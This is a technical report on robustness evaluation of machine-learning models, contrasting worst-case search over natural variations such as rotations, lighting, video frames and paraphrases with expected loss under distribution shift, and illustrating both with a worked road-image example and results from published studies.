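# Worst-case search over natural variations of an input, and why expected loss under distribution shift is hard to estimate

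## Worst-case loss, average loss and distribution shift

Robustness evaluation is the branch of machine learning that measures how well a trained model works when its inputs differ from those in its test data. Inputs can differ in form, as when a slightly crooked camera photographs the same street sign at an angle or a user rephrases a question. They can also differ in mix, as when a kind of case that was rare in testing becomes common in use, even though no single case looks new. Testers usually handle changes of form by searching for the version of each input on which the model does worst, whereas for changes of mix they try to estimate how often the model will go wrong on average. Both methods produce a single number, often an error rate, so their results are easy to confuse.

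In an invented example, developers test a road-image classifier on 10,000 labelled images, of which 100 (1%) were taken at night. The model gets 20% of the night images and 2% of the day images wrong. If we treat these rates as exact for simplicity, it makes 20 errors at night and 198 by day, or 218 in all, for an average error of 2.18%. Researchers sometimes build lopsided test sets like this on purpose. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes one drawn from BDD100k, a large driving dataset, with 1,000 daytime images and 100 night images.

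### Loss, on average and at worst

A *loss* is a number for how bad a model's output is on one case. In classification the simplest choice is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct answer. The *expected loss* is then the average loss over cases drawn from some stated distribution $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{loss}(f(x), y)]$$

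With the 0/1 loss, the average loss is the error rate. Testers can't observe $P$ directly, so they estimate the average from a sample. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) sets up the problem from an outside reviewer's perspective, with a fixed model and a test set of $N$ independent draws from $P$. The estimate is the mean loss over the test set, which is 2.18% for the road images.

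The other quantity needs one more object. The *neighbourhood* of an input, $N(x)$, is the bounded set of natural variations of $x$ that should leave the correct answer unchanged; papers also call it a semantic neighbourhood or a perturbation set. A *perturbation* is one change that turns $x$ into another member of the set, for instance a rotation by three degrees. How to draw the boundary is a problem of its own. Given a boundary, the *worst-case loss* is

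$$\mathbb{E}_P\left[\max_{x' \in N(x)} \text{loss}(f(x'), y)\right]$$

The tester takes the maximum inside the average. She finds the largest loss in each image's own neighbourhood, then averages these losses over all the images. With the 0/1 loss, the result is the share of images that have at least one failing variation.

Suppose a search over small rotations and brightness changes finds a variation that the model misclassifies for 10% of the road images, or 1,000 images. Each image's neighbourhood includes the unaltered image, so the 1,000 include the 218 that the model already got wrong. The model classifies the other 782 correctly as recorded but misclassifies at least one altered version of each.

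The score depends on where the tester takes the maximum. If she took it over all images at once, the 0/1 loss would be 1 whenever any image failed, which is useless as a score. She could instead apply the same perturbation to every image and report the loss for the worst perturbation. That figure can never exceed the per-image one, and it is often much lower. For example, if 400 images fail only when rotated to the left, another 400 fail only when rotated to the right, and no others fail, the worst single rotation produces 400 errors, while the per-image maximum gives 800.

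The natural variations in $N(x)$ differ from the better-known adversarial noise, in which an attacker alters pixel values by amounts too small for a person to see. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) illustrates the difference with two examples: a picture of a panda with invisible noise added, and a traffic sign seen on a sunny day and then in a snowstorm. The snow changes many pixels by a lot but doesn't change the sign's meaning. The formula is the same in both cases, but the maximum is taken over a different set, and the paper notes that adding bounded noise is a special case. A model trained to withstand one set of changes may be weak against the other. *Investigating Distributional Robustness* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) used an image-generating network to alter the content of pictures and measured how large a change was needed to make a classifier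 give a chosen wrong label. For coarse features such as the shape of objects, the mean change needed was 33 and 29, on the paper's scale, for two classifiers trained against pixel noise, and 97 and 89 for two ordinary classifiers. For fine detail the order reversed: 141 and 102 for the classifiers trained against pixel noise, and 24 and 7.4 for the ordinary ones. A good score against pixel noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to rotations, weather or lighting.

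### When the mix of cases changes

So far, every average has been over $P$, the distribution that supplied the test data. The *shifted distribution* $Q$ is the distribution of cases that arise in use, when it differs from $P$. Much of the literature instead compares training data with test data, because the goal there is to train better models. For a finished model, the difference between test data and use is what matters, and the same mathematics applies.

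Suppose half the road images in use show the road at night. The expected loss under $Q$ is then half of 20% plus half of 2%, or 11%, about five times the figure from the test, even though the model is the same and no image is harder than before. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) gives the general rule that, with two groups, the change in average loss equals the change in one group's share times the gap in loss between the groups. Here the night share rises by 49 percentage points and the gap is 18 points, so the average rises by 0.49 × 18 = 8.82 points, from 2.18% to 11%. With more than two groups, the average can change by at most the total share that moves between groups times the gap in loss between the best and worst groups.

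Under this rule, a change of mix is harmless when the groups have equal losses, but whether they do has to be measured. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic shifts, reports that a classifier of land use in satellite images reaches 55.3% accuracy on the Americas and 32.8% on Africa. The paper also examines BDD100K images from different locations, but leaves them out of the benchmark because that shift caused no appreciable drop in performance. The 18-point gap between night and day in the invented example is therefore an assumption, and another driving model might have a much smaller gap.

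The arithmetic's second assumption, which is easier to miss, is that the night images in use are like those in the test, so the model still gets 20% of them wrong. Kim and colleagues build this into their definition, in which the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. If the new night images come from unlit country roads and the old ones from city centres, the 11% is wrong, and you could not tell from the test data.

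*Change is Hard* (2023) sorts such shifts into four basic types and notes that real datasets often contain several at once. A feature may correlate with the correct answer in one dataset but not in the other, an attribute such as night may be scarce, a class may be scarce, or an attribute may be missing altogether. No recalculation can correct for a missing attribute. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a hospital model tested only on data from the emergency department. A reviewer can vary how often events occur in those data, but cannot reliably estimate the model's performance in intensive care, because some events there never happen in an emergency department. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the line between scarce and missing is blurred in practice, since a group may be present in the data at a very low frequency.

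Where every kind of case is at least present, a tester can get from $P$ to $Q$ by weighting. The *density ratio* $w$ is how many times more likely a case is under $Q$ than under $P$. For a night image it is 0.5/0.01 = 50, and for a day image 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, use the standard identity

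$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\text{loss}] = \mathbb{E}_P[w \cdot \text{loss}]$$

For the road images, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 50 × 20% = 10% from the night images plus 0.99 × 0.505 × 2%, or about 1%, from the day images, for a total of about 11%. The identity is exact, but an estimate that gives some images a weight of 50 can be very imprecise.

A *down-sampled distribution* is a shifted distribution obtained by keeping some kinds of case and discarding most of the others, so that few test cases represent it. To make the road test set half night images, the tester keeps all 100 night images and a random 100 of the 9,900 day images. This leaves 200 of the original 10,000 images, or 2%. That fraction is the *retained share* $s$, the largest part of the original population that she can keep and still end up with $Q$.

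The retained share $s$ limits how large the density ratio $w$ can be. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) defines a subpopulation as a component of a mixture, written here as $P = sQ + (1-s)Q'$, where $Q'$ is whatever the tester discards. Since $P$ contains $Q$ with weight $s$, every event is at least $s$ times as likely under $P$ as under $Q$, so $w$ is at most $1/s$. When $s$ is 2%, the limit is 50, which is the weight of a night image.

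In this report, "down-sampled distribution" covers several terms from the literature. Kim and colleagues and Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift". Subbaswamy and colleagues use "worst (1−α)-subsample" for the part of the population, of a given size, on which the model has the highest average loss. Their α is the fraction discarded, whereas Li and colleagues use α for the smallest fraction kept. If the road images can be selected only by whether they show day or night, the half-night mix is also their worst 2% subsample, because it includes every night image and only day images are left to fill the rest.

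Thams and colleagues use "worst-case loss" for the highest expected loss over a set of distributions, whereas this report uses it for the highest loss within $N(x)$ for each input, averaged over inputs. A maximum over distributions leaves each case as it is and changes how much weight each case gets. In one of their examples, a diagnostic model uses the fact that a doctor has ordered a laboratory test as a clue to disease. If the frequency of testing may change without limit, the worst distribution is one in which doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones. The two kinds of maximum are related, because replacing each input by its worst variation produces a new collection of inputs. Dunn and colleagues accordingly remark that one can view an attack as the worst distribution shift within the attacker's powers.

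### Why testers use both

Finding the worst-case loss doesn't require predicting how often each variation occurs. A tester may not know how many cameras will sit three degrees off level, or how often the exposure will be slightly wrong, but she can list the rotations and brightness levels that should make no difference and check whether any of them breaks the model. If she actually finds the worst member of each set, the model will do at least that well on any other choice from the same sets, however often each variation occurs. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) makes the same point, that robustness to an attack covering a well-defined set of perturbations is a lower bound on robustness to everything in the set.

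The drawback is that worst-case loss ignores how often the model fails across an image's variations. Suppose each road image has 100 equally likely variations, and the 218 images misclassified as recorded are also misclassified in every variation. Another 782 images are classified correctly as recorded but incorrectly in at least one variation. If each of these fails on a single variation, the average error over random variations is about 2.26%, hardly more than the error on the original images. If each fails on half of its variations, the average error rises to about 6.1%, but the worst-case loss is still 10%.

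Worst-case loss can also be much higher than average loss in real tests. In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues applied flips, rotations of up to 10 degrees, slight rescaling and small crops to 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They used a graded loss, which can exceed 1. For a model with standard training, the loss averaged about 0.45 over random transformations and about 5.6 when they kept only the highest loss found for each image. They report the usual complaints that the maximum puts too much weight on the worst case and that the average is not robust enough, and they suspect that people mostly want something in between. They propose a family of scores with an adjustable parameter that ranges from the plain average to the maximum. However, any setting short of the maximum still requires a distribution over the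 perturbations.

Calculating an expected loss requires a forecast of how often each variation will occur, and deployment decisions often depend on such a forecast. An operator who wants to know how many misread images to plan for cannot work this out from the fact that 10% of images have at least one variation that the model misreads. The expected error of 11% does answer the question, but only if half the images are taken at night. If only 10% are, the expected error is 3.8%.

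The worst-case loss also has this problem in part. It doesn't require a forecast of variations within each neighbourhood, but it is still an average over inputs drawn from $P$. The 1,000 road images with a failing variation could include as few as 20 night images (the ones the model already gets wrong) or all 100. Under the half-night mix, the worst-case loss could therefore be anywhere between about 15% and 55%, and the 10% from the original test set doesn't determine where in that range it falls.

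## How a neighbourhood of natural variations is defined and bounded

The 10% worst-case loss in the road-image example depends on which variations the tester included in each neighbourhood $N(x)$. Adding variations can raise the largest loss in a neighbourhood but never lower it, so the score can only rise or stay the same. If she tried rotations of up to 3 degrees but cameras in use sit up to 8 degrees off level, her neighbourhoods miss some of the real variation and 10% may be too low. Suppose she also let the brightness fall so far that nobody could read the signs. If 300 of the 1,000 failing images fail only in these unreadable versions, those failures are false and the meaningful figure is 7%.

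The usual scoring rule compares the model's output on each variation with the correct answer for the original input, so it can't detect false failures. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that *robust accuracy*, which is 1 minus the worst-case loss when the loss is 0 or 1, therefore measures stability rather than correctness. If an edit turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, a model that answers "dog" is right but is scored as wrong. Building a neighbourhood requires a source of variations, a limit on them, and some reason to believe that the correct answer is the same for all of them.

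### Transformations with a range of settings

The simplest supply is a formula. The tester picks a transformation $T_\theta$ with an adjustable setting $\theta$, such as an angle, and a range $\Theta$ of allowed settings:

$$N(x) = \{T_\theta(x) : \theta \in \Theta\}$$

With several transformations, $\theta$ is a list of settings, such as an angle, a sideways shift and a brightness. The range allowed for these settings limits the set of variations. The person who chooses the range relies on their own judgement that no setting within it would change the correct answer.

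One judgement about the range of variations has to cover every image. A handwritten 8 is still an 8 after a half-turn, but a 6 becomes a 9. The flips that Rice and colleagues applied to small photographs were harmless because a mirrored dog is still a dog, but flipping a left-turn arrow makes it a right-turn arrow. If the range has to preserve the label of every image, it is limited by the image whose label changes most easily and is narrower than it needs to be for the others.

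Limiting how much pixel values can change doesn't separate natural variations from changes that alter what a picture shows. Muthukumar and colleagues take a photograph of a rose hip from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and alter it in four ways. The largest change to any pixel value is 240 on a scale of 255 each time. The picture still shows a rose hip after added noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation, but the fourth alteration turns it into a picture of something else. Any limit that allows the blur therefore also allows the fourth alteration.

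They propose a distance that depends on the task. For an image $x$, they call a direction *unsafe* if moving far enough along it changes the correct answer, and they estimate these directions from training images that carry other labels. A change $\delta$ then has the *projected displacement*

$$d(x, \delta) = \sup_{u} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u\rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

Here $u$ runs over the unsafe directions, $\langle \delta, u\rangle$ is how far $\delta$ moves the image along $u$, and $g(x,u)$ is how far the image can move along $u$ before the correct answer changes. Suppose there is one unsafe direction, and the answer changes after 2 units. A move of 1 unit along it has a displacement of 0.5, while a move of 3 units at right angles to it has a displacement of 0, although the second move is three times as large. A tester can also include a class hierarchy, or a mask that marks which parts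 of the image matter.

Muthukumar and colleagues report that on ImageNet the changes with small projected displacement include strong noise, blur and compression, but not changes that alter the label. However, the exact definition requires the true boundary between classes, which is unknown. The practical version uses the available training images instead, so it can miss an unsafe direction that none of them represents.

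### Frames from the same video

A tester can also use real pictures that already differ slightly, such as consecutive video frames, which show the same scene with small changes in position, focus and light. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) built two test sets, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust, from existing video collections. From each video they picked a random frame, the *anchor*, and took up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way) as candidates.

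The answer can change even between frames that are close in time, since the camera may swing away or the animal may turn its back. Four expert annotators therefore reviewed 71,660 pairs of an anchor and a nearby frame. They looked at one pair at a time, because people who watch a sequence can miss large changes. They rejected a pair if the label was wrong, if there was significant motion or a significant change in background or blur, or if a distinctive feature such as a dog's face was visible in only one of the two frames. They then reviewed the rejected and doubtful pairs together and kept a frame only if a strict majority found it similar. They kept about 81% of the pairs, leaving 3,139 sets with 57,897 images and a median of 20 similar frames per set.

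Shankar and colleagues score a model by its *pm-k* accuracy, where "pm" stands for plus or minus $k$ frames:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{pm-}k} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{b \in N_k(a_i)} L_{0/1}(f(b), y_i)$$

In this formula, $a_i$ is an anchor with correct label $y_i$, $N_k(a_i)$ is the set of approved frames at most $k$ frames away, and $L_{0/1}$ is the 0/1 loss. The score is therefore 1 minus the worst-case loss, with the approved frames as the neighbourhood. Each set holds only about 20 frames, so the tester can run the model on all of them and be sure of finding the worst.

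They tested 45 classifiers, all convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition at the time. These are some of the results for $k = 10$:

| Model | ImageNet-Vid-Robust, anchor → worst frame | YTBB-Robust, anchor → worst frame |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary ImageNet training | 67.5% → 52.5% | 57.0% → 43.8% |
| ResNet-50, further trained on video frames | 80.8% → 65.7% | 91.4% → 82.0% |
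| ResNet-152, further trained on video frames (best model) | 84.8% → 70.2% | 92.9% → 84.7% |
| ResNeXt-101, trained against pixel noise | 54.3% → 40.8% | 53.6% → 43.2% |

On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, further training on video frames raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 by 13 points, but accuracy still dropped by about 15 points on the worst frames. The model trained against pixel noise had a somewhat smaller drop than the ordinary ResNet-50 but was less accurate, even on the worst frames. These figures are from 2019 and may not apply to current classifiers.

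Much of the drop comes from taking the maximum in the formula. In an earlier study by Gu and colleagues, which also used video frames up to 0.3 seconds apart, the best classifiers lost only about 3% accuracy. Shankar and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to their own stricter score.

"Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?" scored the same ResNet-152 with and without human review of the frames, which gives an idea of how much a loose neighbourhood can distort a result. The paper reports that review shrank the drop in accuracy from the anchor frame to the worst nearby frame by 1.8 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and by 1.1 on YTBB-Robust, although its printed accuracies give 1.6 and 1.8. Either way, most of the drop remains, so dissimilar frames can't be its main cause. Review had a larger effect on the worst-case loss itself, which fell from 35.9% to 29.8% on ImageNet-Vid-Robust,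 partly because the annotators also removed mislabelled and blurry anchors.

The remaining weakness of these sets is that they are small. For example, a set drawn from a clip of a sunny street contains no snow. The ten-frame limit also covers different lengths of time in different videos, from a sixth of a second to more than a second, because the ImageNet-Vid videos run at 9 to 59 frames per second.

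### Sets learned from pairs

Snow, or the light from a different window, is hard to write as a formula and rarely turns up within a third of a second of video. But it may be possible to photograph the same scene in both conditions. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, start from such pairs, an original $x$ and a real variation $\tilde{x}$, and train a generator $g$ to produce more variations. The generator takes an image and a short list of numbers $z$, called a *latent code*, and different codes give different variations. A limit on the size of the code gives the neighbourhood:

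$$N(x) = \{g(z, x) : \|z\| \le \epsilon\}$$

Nobody has written down what this set should contain, so Wong and Kolter define two properties for checking it against the data. A set has the *necessary subset* property for a pair if it contains some $x'$ close to the real variation $\tilde{x}$, meaning $d(x', \tilde{x}) \le \delta$ for a distance $d$ such as the mean squared difference between pixels. Worst-case search depends on this property because it cannot find a failure on a variation that the set lacks.

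The second property, *sufficient likelihood*, is about codes drawn at random from within the radius. Each code $z$ gives a probability distribution over images centred on $g(z,x)$, and the average density of the real variation $\tilde{x}$ under these distributions must be at least some stated value. A set can pass the first check and fail this one if it contains a good copy of $\tilde{x}$ that random draws almost never reach. Sufficient likelihood matters when random variations are used as extra training data or to estimate an average.

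Wong and Kolter prove that one kind of generative model, the *conditional variational autoencoder*, gives both properties if its training goes well. It has three parts. The encoder takes both images of a pair and returns a normal distribution $q$ over the codes that could account for the change. The prior network takes only the original and returns a normal distribution $p$ over codes. The third part, the decoder, is the generator $g$. Training maximises

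$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid \tilde{x}, x)}[\log p(\tilde{x} \mid z, x)] - \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tilde{x}, x) \,\|\, p(z \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the varied image accurately. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior. After training, the tester needs only the original image, and takes all codes within a radius $\epsilon$ of the prior's centre, with distance measured in the prior's standard deviations.

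The first theorem gives the necessary subset property in two steps. Suppose the squared error of the reproduction, averaged over the encoder's codes, is 0.009, and consider a ball around the encoder's centre that holds 90% of the probability. At least one code in the ball must have an error of 0.009/0.9 = 0.01 or less, since otherwise the average would exceed 0.009. A small KL term means the encoder's centre and spread are close to the prior's, so this code also lies within a limited distance of the prior's centre. If the ball has radius $r$ and $K_i$ bounds the KL term in dimension $i$ of the code, that distance is at most $Br + \sqrt{\sum_i K_i}$, where $B$ approaches 1 as the $K_i$ approach 0.

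The second theorem establishes sufficient likelihood by bounding the average error over codes drawn at random from the prior within radius $r$. This bound is the first theorem's bound multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with the $K_i$ and $r$, so it is much weaker. Wong and Kolter add that real autoencoders may never reach the ideal values at which the errors vanish.

Neither theorem limits what else the set contains. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with a function that is zero except for a spike of height $a$ and width $2/a^2$. As $a$ grows, the average falls towards zero while the maximum goes to infinity. Similarly, a generator can reproduce the real variations well on average and still produce something very different for a few codes, and a search for the highest loss may well end up at those codes. Forbidding images that are far from the observed variation would be wrong,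 because a digit tilted to the left differs a lot from the same digit tilted to the right, and both belong in the set. The method therefore has little to keep the correct answer fixed across the set except that it was fixed in the training pairs.

Wong and Kolter choose the smallest radius that contains the encoder's centre for every pair in a held-out sample, so a single extreme pair can determine it. They accept that the set may then include other kinds of change, and argue that in the context of attacks a set that is too large is generally better than one that is too small. That is sensible for someone training a defence, but a tester who publishes a score also has to consider that an oversized set can make a model look less accurate than it would be under natural variations. In one experiment they learned a lighting set from about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting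 conditions. A model that labels the materials in a picture, trained with a fixed lighting angle, reached 37.2% accuracy on real changes of lighting. Under worst-case lighting from the learned set, it reached 26.3% at a radius of 7.35, 24.2% at 8.81 and 14.9% at 17. We can't tell from these scores how much of the drop at the largest radius comes from lighting that could really occur.

### Edits steered by named concepts

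A learned set covers only the kinds of change for which someone has collected pairs. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) avoids collecting pairs by describing the change in words to a ready-made image editor. The method starts from a requirement, which consists of a precondition and a required response. For a driving model, one requirement is that the car must not accelerate if another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. Domain experts then list features that the precondition doesn't mention, such as the background or the colour of the vehicle in front. Changing these features should not change the correct response, because they are irrelevant to the requirement.

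The experts arrange the features in trees that run from the general to the specific, for instance from colour to green and blue. A diffusion model, an image generator that can follow written instructions, changes one feature at a time and is prompted to preserve the rest of the scene. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then compares the failing pictures with their originals and lists what changed. SeFaR groups these descriptions and uses the most common ones for the next round of edits. It found this way that teal vehicles caused failures, although teal wasn't in the experts' tree.

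This kind of neighbourhood has no radius and is instead limited by the name of the feature to change and an instruction to leave everything else alone. How those words change the image depends on the editing model, so Mozumder and colleagues checked whether the edited images still met the precondition. They used trained classifiers for images from a driving simulator and a test rover, and a model that answers questions about images for photographs from Mars. On average, 93.4% of the edited images passed.

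The model under test gave the wrong response on an average of 16.3% of the edited images. This rate does not apply to irrelevant features in general, because the researchers had first excluded most of the combinations of requirement and feature in which the broadest edits caused no failures. Some of the failures may also be false, because the procedure counts every wrong response as a failure without confirming that the precondition still holds. If all of the 6.6% of images that failed the check were counted as failures, they would make up about two fifths of the 16.3%.

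The true share is probably much smaller, because the classifiers are only about 95% accurate, and when Mozumder and colleagues looked at the images with the lowest pass rates, they judged that the precondition still held. For some edits, lost preconditions could explain only a small part of the failures. For example, one requirement is that a car in the leftmost lane, outside an intersection, must not steer left. After background edits, the model met this requirement in only 9.7% of the images, although around 90% of them passed the precondition check.

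The check can also fail if the requirement is incomplete, because a picture can meet the precondition and still need a different response. Another requirement is that the car accelerates if its light is green and no vehicle is close in front. If an edit to the background put a pedestrian on the road, the precondition would still hold, but accelerating would be wrong.

It is also harder to prove anything about a set defined in words than about a range of angles. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) notes that most methods for certifying that a prediction won't change deal with geometric or pixel-level transformations, and proposes one for semantic changes, such as changes in shape, size or style.

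### Rewordings of a text

For text, a list of synonyms takes the place of a range of angles. The neighbourhood of a sentence contains every version that swaps some of its words for listed alternatives, perhaps with a limit on the number of swaps. Without a limit, a ten-word question with five alternatives for each word has $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, versions.

But they all have the same grammatical structure. If each swap replaces one word with one other, no number of swaps turns "Who wrote the novel that this film is based on?" into "This film comes from a novel. Who's the author?" People who rephrase a question change its order, split it in two, leave things out or add context, and a word-swap set contains none of these changes. A model could answer all 60 million versions correctly and still fail when a person rewords the question. The set can also be too large, because it can include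 swaps that change the meaning. "Lender" can replace "bank" in a question about mortgages but not in one about rivers.

Whole-sentence paraphrases cover more variations. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli have a language model write new paraphrases for each evaluation, and they use reference ratings of sentence similarity to support the claim that the paraphrases preserve meaning. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez represent a rewording as a learned change in a model's internal numbers rather than as a sentence, and call it a "latent continuous paraphrase". This makes the variation easy to adjust, but a given change may not correspond to any sentence.

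Testers often limit paraphrases by setting a maximum distance between the *embeddings* of the original text and the paraphrase. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and similar texts usually get similar lists. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) takes embeddings from the middle layer of a small language model and measures two distances, one between a question and its paraphrase and one between the two questions with the model's answers attached. Most of the paraphrases that made models fail were ones where adding the answers increased the distance.

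Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, analyse the common case in which one model measures closeness and another is under test. Write $e_P$ for the embedding that measures closeness, the *proxy*, and $e_M$ for the representation inside the tested model, the *target*. The neighbourhood of a text is

$$N_\eta(x) = \{x' : \|e_P(x') - e_P(x)\| \le \eta\}$$

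and the question is how far $e_M$ can move within it. Since sentences don't vary smoothly, they approximate small rewordings of $x$ by a continuous vector $u$. The squared movement of the proxy is then about $u^\top B u$ and that of the target about $u^\top A u$, where the matrices $B$ and $A$ record how sensitive each is to each direction of rewording. The largest squared movement of the target is

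$$\eta^2 \lambda^*, \qquad \lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}$$

The number $\lambda^*$, the top generalised eigenvalue of $A$ and $B$, shows how much more the target can move than the proxy.

Suppose a sentence can be reworded in two directions, by changing its word order or its formality. The proxy moves by 1 per unit of either change, while the target moves by 0.5 per unit of word order and by 3 per unit of formality. Then $\lambda^*$ is $3^2 = 9$, and with a limit $\eta$ of 0.1 the target can move by at most $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. If the sentence's representation lies 0.4 from the boundary between two answers, then in this approximation no rewording in the neighbourhood changes the answer. If it lies 0.2 away, a change of formality might change the answer if it moves the representation towards the boundary.

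The approximation holds only for small rewordings, and it fails when the proxy doesn't respond at all to a direction that moves the target. The ratio then has no upper limit, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari exclude such directions or adjust the matrix $B$. A tester can't dismiss these directions as easily, because a large $\lambda^*$ shows only that the two models respond differently to a change, and the proxy may be the one that is wrong. If an embedding barely separates "Profit rose to 12 million" from "Profit fell to 12 million", the neighbourhood of the first sentence contains the second. A financial sentiment classifier that correctly labels one positive and the other negative would then count as having failed.

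## Searching for the worst variation of an image or scene

Once a tester has chosen a neighbourhood, she has to find the variation in it with the highest loss. If the neighbourhood is a set of about 20 video frames, as in the tests by Shankar and colleagues, she can run the model on every frame. But a rotation angle can take any value in its range, so she has to choose which angles to try.

The methods below all start with a model, an image with its correct answer, and a range for each setting. They return the values that gave the highest loss among those tried. The *search budget* is the number of variations tried, or model queries made, per image.

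### Grids and random draws

*Grid search* takes evenly spaced values of each setting and tries every combination. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They combined 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles to make 775 versions of each image. An ordinary classifier was right on 92.6% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but it was right on all 775 versions for only 2.8% of the images. Rotations lowered accuracy more than shifts did. The classifier was right on every version for 24.7% of the images when the grid contained only rotations, and for 66.2% when it contained only shifts.

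Turning a picture pushes its corners out of the frame, which might explain some of these failures. Engstrom and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a black border around each image, so that nothing was cut off. The grid still reduced accuracy to 6.6%.

A grid can miss failures that lie between its points. Here the angles are 2 degrees apart, so if only the angle varies, the grid will catch any range of failing angles wider than 2 degrees but may miss a narrower one. In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) tested this by comparing the 775 transformations with a finer grid of 10 × 10 × 75 = 7,500. Across three datasets and three training methods, accuracy was a further 0.4 to 2.5 points lower on the finer grid. The largest drop was on CIFAR-10, from 68.1% to 65.7%.

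For these models, the coarse grid gave results close to the finer grid's with about a tenth of the computation. But all of them had been trained to withstand rotations and shifts, and the gap might be larger for a model without such training. A tester who refines a grid should keep the old points, for example by halving the spacing, because a grid without them can miss failures she has already found.

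*Worst-of-k* search draws $k$ settings at random from the allowed ranges, runs the model on each, and keeps the one with the highest loss. It needs no access to the model's internals, and the tester can stop at any time. But it can miss rare failures by chance, and we can calculate how often.

Let $p$ be the fraction of an image's neighbourhood on which the model fails, so that one random draw finds a failure with probability $p$ and misses with probability $1-p$. If the draws are independent, all $k$ of them miss with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore

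$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a failure occupies a fraction $p$ = 1% of the neighbourhood, the chance of finding it is 10% with 10 draws, 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. A 95% chance takes about $3/p$ draws, so a failure that occupies 0.1% of the neighbourhood takes about 3,000.

In the road-image example, the model misclassifies 218 of the 10,000 images in every variation and another 782 in at least one, so the true worst-case loss is 10%. Suppose the model fails on 1% of the neighbourhood of each of those 782 images. With 10 draws per image, the tester would find a failure for about 75 of them and report a worst-case loss of 2.9%. With 100 draws she would report about 7.1%, and with 300 about 9.6%.

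Real images differ greatly in $p$. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the ordinary classifier was right on 60.9% of images after one random transformation, so the average $p$ was about 39%. If every image had this $p$, ten draws would find a failure for 99.3% of them. Ten draws found one for only 79.9%, so many images had a much smaller $p$ and others a larger one. A few draws expose the images that fail on much of their neighbourhood, and most of the draws in a larger search go to the other images.

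### Why following the gradient works poorly

*Projected gradient ascent* uses the loss at one setting to choose the next, which seems less wasteful than drawing settings at random. It starts from a random setting and calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if the angle or the shifts changed slightly. It then takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss fastest. If the step goes outside the allowed range, the method moves back to the nearest allowed setting. It repeats this process from each new setting.

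The method needs access to the inside of the model. It also needs a graded loss, because the 0/1 loss is flat almost everywhere and has no useful gradient. For adversarial pixel noise it is the standard approach and works well. Engstrom and colleagues tried it on rotations and shifts with 200 steps per image. These are the accuracies they found for classifiers with ordinary training on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet:

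| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient ascent, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a 200-step gradient search lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random transformation did. Taking the worst of ten random transformations lowered accuracy more than gradient search on all three datasets, and took much less computation.

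To find out why, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift. The surface had many local peaks, most of them low. A gradient search climbs the nearest peak and stops there, because every small step from the top leads down. Suppose an image fails between 5 and 7 degrees and again between 20 and 22, with a low peak at 13 degrees. A search that starts at 12 degrees will get stuck at 13, however many steps it takes. Real images did often fail in separate ranges of angles like these. On MNIST there were fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives little indication of which way to go.

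Pixel noise is different because the search can change thousands of values independently. In earlier experiments, the peaks in the loss over that space tended to have similar heights, so it matters little which one the search reaches. With only two shifts and an angle to adjust, the search can more easily get stuck at a low peak. Restarting it from many random settings would help, but much of the benefit would then come from the random draws.

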